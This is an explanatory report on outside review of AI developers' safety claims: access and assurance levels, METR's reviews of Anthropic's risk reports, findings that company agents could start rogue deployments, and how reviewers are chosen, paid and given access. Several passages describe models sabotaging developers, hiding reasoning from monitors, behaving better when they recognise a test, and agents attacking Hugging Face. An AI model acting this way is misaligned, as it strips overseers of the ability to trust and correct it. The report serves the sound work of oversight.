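The most useful review depends on which error officials suspect, and it isn't always the deepest one. Officials who worry about a careless test would learn more from an afternoon reading randomly chosen transcripts than from a week of interviews. If they suspect selective reporting, they need a list of all the runs. No method reliably detects evaluation awareness, so a reviewer has to combine several kinds of weak evidence.

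### Does the company follow its own rules?

A reviewer may also check whether a company did what it promised in its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025.

In the invented case, a compliance reviewer would check that staff ran the hacking test before release, compared the score with the 50 percent threshold and told the right managers. The company could pass all these checks with a threshold that was far too high. Compliance is also hard to judge when a threshold uses a phrase like "significantly help". Homewood and colleagues suggest turning the framework into a list of specific controls that a reviewer can check.

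The review could draw on organisation charts and public documents, internal reports, staff interviews, or the company's code and monitoring systems. In the "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm would read only the organisation charts and public documents, and the company would announce that a review had taken place. This might confirm that a safety committee exists, but it couldn't find most of the faults in the table.

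The "comprehensive" version would add domain experts and use all four kinds of source. The company would delay some decisions until it complied in key areas. Even this review would happen only every 12 months, while Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro within about two months. An annual reviewer would need to check past releases as well as the current one.

### What access does a reviewer need?

The word "access" can cover very different arrangements. Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it, and time.

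With "black-box" access to a model, the reviewer sends prompts and reads the outputs. "Grey-box" access also lets the reviewer do things like retrain the model on chosen data or see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. "White-box" access lets the reviewer inspect and change the model's internal calculations. Developers can also share information, including details of the training data, the settings of the released product, their own test results and the safeguards.

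Deeper model access can save reviewers a lot of work. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, a black-box reviewer needs 2,995 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A reviewer who can see the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular short answer directly.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into Access Levels.

| Level | Model access | Information about the developer's tests | Time |
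|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards | Assertions about the tests, including conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds retraining and word probabilities | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds the model's internal calculations | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

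The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. In that time, reviewers can find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The levels are convenient labels, but they include full transcripts only at the top level, AL3. Recomputing a score from transcripts is a simple form of review that doesn't require using the model. A reviewer at AL2 could retrain the invented model and still never learn that the developer's tool had crashed. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer need not offer the same level for every kind of access, and it would often make sense to share transcripts long before granting white-box access. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box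 methods on a closed model.

### How confident can an auditor be?

Access describes what reviewers receive. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment |
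| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results; careless practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

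The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level that existing practice had reached. They recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels were not yet feasible, and AAL-4 would depend partly on cryptographic checks still in development.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors could be expected to catch several of the faults in this section. They would rerun a sample of the developer's evaluations, inspect some of its logs and check that the model they examined was the one in use. At AAL-1, auditors would largely accept what the developer told them.

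Brundage and colleagues also warn about "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. Even a perfect review of the invented hacking test would not detect these errors. Auditors may study the flagship product while the company uses a riskier model internally. The developer may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a product's safeguards don't help if someone can steal the model from a poorly protected server.

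METR's arrangement with Anthropic has some but not all features of AAL-3. That level requires authority to examine any system or decision, several accredited auditors, and payment from a source other than the company.

### Could a developer fool the reviewer?

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk with more access than it had received for any earlier evaluation. It said it still had to assume good faith in many of the company's answers, and it did not think its practices would withstand a developer that was trying to game the review.

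This admission matters less for ordinary mistakes. Crashed tools, poor prompts and wrong answer keys don't require a dishonest developer, and a company that wants an accurate result will usually help a reviewer find them. The admission matters much more when a bad result would stop a valuable release, because the company has the strongest reason to mislead. Officials shouldn't treat a review that caught ordinary mistakes as proof that the same process would work when such a release is at stake.

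Reviewers can make deception harder by choosing their own samples, asking for records without notice and comparing sources that different people control. To hide a test run, a developer might then have to alter both the register and the computing logs, and persuade several employees to give the same false account. A determined company could still do this, but it would have to involve more people, any of whom might reveal the deception.

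Developers can reasonably object that deep review creates security risks, since an unreleased AI model would be a tempting target. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that public companies suffered through third parties between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a cloud compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's data. The count doesn't show how risky a review is, because it covers many kinds of third party and the number of engagements without an incident is unknown.

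Companies in other industries limit the danger with reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of every file a reviewer opens. AI developers can keep the model on their own servers and let reviewers work through a restricted interface. Reviewers may also find security weaknesses that the company can then fix.

The time a review takes is harder to reduce. Lawyers must check documents and staff must answer questions, and some of this work is the same for a small company as for a large one. A long review may also delay a release, or the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the findings no longer apply.

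These objections are weakest against the simpler forms of review. Reading two dozen random transcripts in the developer's office would take an expert a few days at most and wouldn't expose the model to theft. Retraining an unreleased model without its safeguards is much riskier, and is easier to justify when the developer's score is close to a threshold or when a mistake would cause severe harm.

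## What have outside reviewers found in developers' risk reports?

Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR review parts of four risk reports, and METR has published the reviews. These reviews are probably the best public record of what outsiders find when they check a developer's whole argument instead of a single test.

| METR's review | Subject | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view of the rating |
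|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found some of the supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February 2026 report | Very low | Agreed, but not on the report's evidence |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | Low | Agreed, but questioned the method |
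| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August 2026 report | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a threshold |

METR agreed with the rating every time, so most of what the reviews add concerns the arguments and evidence behind it.

### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic defines "sabotage" as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In its pilot report, Anthropic considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 might do this, such as planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was very low: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

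METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the private evidence METR received. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critical review by its own stress-testing team, and samples of data from its tests of the model's behaviour. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and followed up in writing and in calls. It asked, for example, how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could publish the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

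METR rated 16 of the report's claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. The main dispute was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model planning something complicated would leave signs in its written reasoning that a monitor could see. METR thought this might not apply to simple thoughts, such as recognising a test or holding a bad goal. A model might act on these by something like instinct, without writing anything down. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and thought the model was too limited to do much damage anyway.

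Some of the smaller objections concerned evidence that didn't support the claim. Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into ignoring its instructions as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. METR also thought that software that is very expensive to run, such as a system that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, might make Opus 4 reliable on tasks of an hour or more.

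An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic resolved some issues by revising its report and others by answering METR's questions, so only part of the drop came from changes to the report. METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise redacted material about differences between its models. The final report mentions that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more computing went into training Opus 4. METR thought the redactions were reasonable, though its agreement that Opus 4.1 was also low-risk relied on information the public can't see.

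### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed a copy of the risk report that included five passages missing from the public version, and added its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from unreleased tests.

METR's main criticism in its summary of the review concerned Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in these tests because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. It recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and of reasoning that hides a model's intentions.

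METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was confident partly because people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. If METR had done the same review before release, it would have been less sure of the conclusion.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that too. METR expected the public report to change in line with the revision, but advised readers to use its review of the original. This is sensible, because readers who saw only the second review might have credited Anthropic alone with the quality the report reached after outside criticism.

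### Automated research in the February report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered several dangers, including the possibility of AI automating research and development. A model that could do this might speed up work on more powerful AI or on weapons beyond people's ability to control it. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

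METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, question wording and coarse answer options. It cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a "no".

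Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 15 say no. At the 95 percent confidence level, as many as 18 percent of all its researchers could still think it could. If one of the 15 had left the question blank, that figure would rise only to 19 percent. The miscount in Anthropic's survey therefore probably mattered less than the sample size, but only someone who compared the summary with the responses could have found the error.

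METR's other objection turned out to matter more. Anthropic had mostly considered whether a model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could automate it fully.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone. It agreed because of what had happened since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. As with the sabotage report, METR published an updated review to accompany the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In that version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged the conclusion inadequately supported.

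### Misalignment in the August report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its next Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of its models as of 15 July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

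The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the company's report when it came out. METR's reviews came about through its own dealings with Anthropic.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

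Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented on a draft, but kept all its conclusions. METR's agreement carries limited weight because its evidence was narrow. It had to assume that Anthropic described its tests and safeguards correctly, whereas for the pilot report it had interviewed staff and looked at samples of test data.

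### Did the August report understate the speed of research?

METR had much more evidence for its review of automated research. The dispute was about a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

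In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research. But it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of that work, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, noted that the report also showed the models' abilities growing at an increasing rate. Anthropic still considered this short of its policy's definition, "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

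METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

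These two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. A company could double its research speed with models that are still too weak or too well supervised to cause a catastrophe. But a company that crosses the threshold should already have its extra security and monitoring in place, so a late announcement could delay those precautions even if nothing has yet gone wrong.

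The understatement doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, because METR kept working until late October and could see results that the company didn't have when it wrote the report. Still, a legislator who read the public version in August would have read that the threshold had not yet been reached, and would have had no way to discover that an outsider with the private figures might disagree.

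The correction also took time. METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the date to which the report's assessment applied. Anthropic had by then finished training at least two further models, going by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### How METR measured the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. The material METR received included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing used in training, staff surveys and internal analyses, according to a METR summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded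 some topics for the same reason.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would have risen by 19 points a year since October 2025, although the data would fit anything from 15 to 28. Some acceleration is well supported, but whether the pace has doubled is much less certain, because the data would fit rates both below and above 20 points a year. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

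The table shows the main published evidence.

| Evidence | What METR found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Index of test scores | Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate | The tests cover well-specified tasks that are easy to check |
| Computing used in training | Its growth had not sped up enough to explain the change | This rules out only one cause |
| Staff interviews | AI mostly assists researchers, with some signs that it will soon do more alone | Anthropic excluded sensitive topics |
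| Informal staff polls | Users of the newest internal model felt about 12 times as productive | People answered quickly, and their own speed isn't the company's speed |
| Search for bottlenecks | No significant ones likely to stop progress within 12 months | METR's view changed several times as it learned more |

The index could exaggerate the acceleration if models are improving faster on easily checked tasks than on the other things people want from them. The baseline may also be too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR noted growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the example were 13 points a year instead of 10, a rate of 19 would be a speed-up of about 1.5.

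METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, but the polls conflict with the index less than they appear to. If a hypothetical ten-day project is split equally between writing code and waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the project still takes about 5.4 days, so the team works only 1.8 times as fast. A researcher can therefore honestly report an enormous gain while the company as a whole moves about twice as fast.

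The finding depends heavily on models that outsiders can't use. METR had scores for three unreleased models that were better than anything available to the public. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed its higher figure to the newer models. According to thezvi, a reader with data on only the public models could still argue that there had been a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. An outside laboratory that tested every model on sale might have missed the acceleration.

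METR doesn't seem to have set out to find this result. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### Was AI the cause?

Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute at a faster rate. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October, though this was very uncertain.

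AI's share of the speed-up affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the company has described the threshold both as a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, whatever the cause, and as work moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Suppose the true speed-up is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate, so AI has made the work about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic would then be almost at the threshold by the first description but further from it by the second.

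This is a rough calculation. If Anthropic's researchers already had useful help from AI before October 2025, the true speed-up over research without AI is larger than 1.9. Ajeya Cotra read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work.

Few people outside Anthropic and METR can settle the question, because the public report leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important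 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A second reviewer with the same material might have reached a noticeably different figure.

METR depended on Anthropic's staff. The two it worked with most closely collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. They probably knew more about this subject than anyone else, and METR could hardly have done the study without them. But an error they made in assembling the data might have affected both Anthropic's estimates and METR's.

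### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, replied the day the report came out, writing that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not announce that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. He promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's own analysis, including where it stood against its policy, and new steps on safety and security.

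McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

This is a good reason to hide how Anthropic trains its models, but a weaker one for hiding how fast they are improving, since a competitor can't do much with a growth rate alone. ETV Bharat reported that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

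Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A report that its models were improving twice as fast as before might appeal to investors, so the company had less to lose from this finding than from one that its models were dangerous. The episode shows that Anthropic would let METR publish an unwelcome opinion about its August report, but it provides little evidence of what the company would do with a finding that threatened a product.

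### METR's review across four companies

Repeated reviews can make Anthropic look worse than companies that have been examined less closely. The closest to a fair comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. In this pilot, METR assessed the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March.

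METR made its own assessment here instead of checking a developer's report. It examined whether the AI agents that the companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the main conclusion was that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments.

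The company that had invited the most scrutiny was therefore not the only one with the problem. The public could also examine more of the basis for this conclusion than for the later one on acceleration, because METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its findings beyond what the report noted.

### What is missing for the other companies

As of early November 2026, no other large developer appears to have had a comparable series of published outside reviews of its risk reports.

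OpenAI comes closest to Anthropic in outside review, mostly through tests of its models. METR lists 15 reports on its model evaluations, and nine of them cover OpenAI models that it tested with the company's cooperation. For GPT-5, OpenAI also answered a checklist like the one METR later gave Anthropic. METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss before its release. But each of these reviews covered one model, and none followed OpenAI's overall argument about risk from one report to the next, as METR has done with Anthropic.

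None of METR's 15 reports covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. Barrett's review of Google DeepMind's case on scheming is useful, but it covers only one argument. The four-company pilot is the main example of outside review for Meta.

xAI is further behind. It has given METR access to its models and free use of them, but METR does not include it among the companies that have helped pilot its risk assessments, a list that does include Amazon. Access to the models doesn't let METR check how xAI supervises the agents that its own staff use, or whether the company's private results agree with what it tells the public.

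Even Anthropic's August report had large parts that METR did not review. METR covered misalignment and automated research, but not the sections on chemical and biological weapons. In those sections, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters had a gap for 11 months before the company noticed, and it revised an earlier risk rating as a result. The report also left cyberattacks out of its core threats, which thezvi found odd. An outside reviewer who followed only the report's own sections would not have assessed that risk.

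## Who sets the terms of an outside review?

A developer that invites an outside review usually chooses the reviewer, decides what the reviewer sees, and has some say over what the reviewer publishes. It may also pay for the work. METR, for example, could publish an unwelcome opinion of Anthropic's August report because Anthropic had agreed to let it. Anthropic could also have picked another reviewer, shown METR less, or kept more of the result private.

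In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give up part of this control. Amodei pledged to bring evaluators into Anthropic with employee-level access. Reuters reported that he wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Over the next two months, both companies announced terms with evaluators, which outsiders can compare with the promises.

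### Choosing the reviewer

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture was already a commercial partner of Anthropic, and Tom's Guide reported that the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. If Faculty wrote a damaging report, Accenture could lose unrelated business with Anthropic.

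A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition, though this doesn't mean Faculty will be lenient. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. In mid-October, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

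A developer that chooses its own reviewer can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose ten reviewers would each estimate the invented model's success rate on hacking tasks, and the true figure is exactly the developer's threshold of 50 percent. Because their methods differ, their estimates vary around 50 with a standard deviation of five points. A reviewer picked at random would report 50 on average. If the developer knew which reviewer would give the lowest estimate and hired that one, it could expect a figure of about 42, even though the reviewer would report its result truthfully and might never learn why it was chosen.

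Developers have practical reasons to choose their own reviewers. Few organisations have the skills to do the work. METR, probably the best known, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, CNBC reported. A company also wants to vet anyone who will handle its unreleased models, and a developer that wants to find its own faults will look for a demanding reviewer. In November, OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called them credible partners but criticised the terms they got.

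Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can reject the company's choice of reviewer for a risk report. This is a partial check, because the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

### What happened when someone else chose the auditors

Some of the best evidence on how it matters who chooses and pays the reviewer comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants had always hired and paid these auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

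Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the first group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Each plant in the second group was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the plants in the second group. In the second year, auditors in that group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

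Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. The new arrangement made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

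Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them. The false reports therefore seem to have come mainly from the incentives, not from a few dishonest firms. But the trial changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements.

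AI reviews differ from Gujarat's audits in ways that affect what to copy. A second engineer can measure a chimney's emissions the same week, but nobody can take a similar reading of the risk that a model will sabotage its developer, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to design. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do roughly the same job, while METR, SecureBio and Goodfire have quite different skills. The plants had to accept an audit and faced a regulator who could punish them, whereas an AI developer that disliked its assigned reviewer could, in most places, refuse the review.

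Repeat checks would be easier to copy. After one reviewer has marked a developer's transcripts, a second could re-mark a random sample without seeing the first reviewer's marks. This would catch careless or lenient marking on questions that have a right answer, such as whether the model found the flag. It would also encourage the first reviewer to be careful, because it wouldn't know which transcripts the second would read.

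### Paying for the review

METR does not accept payment from companies for its assessments and relies on donations instead. In August 2026, it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Relying on donations gives METR some protection, because no single developer can force it to close by cancelling a contract.

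Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that companies give METR access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free use of the best models could be worth a lot to a research group, though this support is less direct than a fee for a particular report.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It said the work was important and urgent, and that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. In the long term, it thinks funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* described independence from the developer as a requirement for evaluators, such as holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. METR's arrangement fits that description better than Accenture's.

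A reviewer who refuses a fee still depends on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

A reviewer that needs to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even if it is unpaid. METR and Redwood Research were unusually frank about this after they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR took no payment for that work. The two nonprofits stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

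*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would both select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates for their assurance levels, even the smallest contribution should cover a demanding, yearlong audit.

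Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and missed or ignored the fraud that destroyed Enron. A fund that chose the assessors would remove that kind of direct tie, but some assessors used to work for AI companies and still hold shares in them, and others may hope for a job there later. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also want professional rules, a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and a limit on how long an assessor works with a single company.

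Rotation has a drawback because METR's later reviews of Anthropic drew on what it had learned from earlier ones, and a new reviewer would have to start again. The plan also has the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund, though an independent nonprofit would run it. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's reports could stop paying. The company would also still control who enters its offices, so the fund deals with only two of the four powers.

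### What may the reviewer see?

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's terms for Apollo, which are the most detailed of the four.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR employees | Six Apollo researchers, for four months |
| Subject | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Four agreed claims about whether models covertly subvert their developer's control |
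| Systems | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records, code, test results and monitoring systems |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that is infeasible or unsafe to share, or that is intellectual property |
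| Publication | No veto; narrowly defined redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence |
| Comment on redactions | METR may question them in public | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms come close to what Amodei promised. UA.News reported that Anthropic encouraged staff to treat the METR team like colleagues working on the same risks, and compared the arrangement with bank supervisors keeping permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound slightly stronger than it is, because a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave. METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its report, which should let readers judge how well the terms worked.

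OpenAI's terms are much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Slack access matters because informal messages can contain doubts that never reach a report. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic drew on informal staff polls that Infobae says took place on Slack. METR thought the polls were weak evidence, but it was able to consider them.

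OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. These are fair points about a first attempt, but the access still wasn't "employee-like". Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. He noted that the company presented the programme as part of its promises under September's White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

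Apollo's review is limited to four claims about subversion, namely that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Six people might make real progress on these in four months, whereas a general instruction to look for danger could leave them reading documents the whole time. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that access is also limited to specific models and periods, so Apollo may have no right to investigate misbehavior by other models or in other periods.

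The other three agreements give reviewers quite different jobs:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI picked the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample training records and intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring systems.
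- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and look for gaps, according to ITPro. Of the four, this is the closest to a review of private evaluation results.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation, which can make a model safer even if the public never learns whether OpenAI's claims are true. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire may find it hard to report neutrally on a company that might still buy it.

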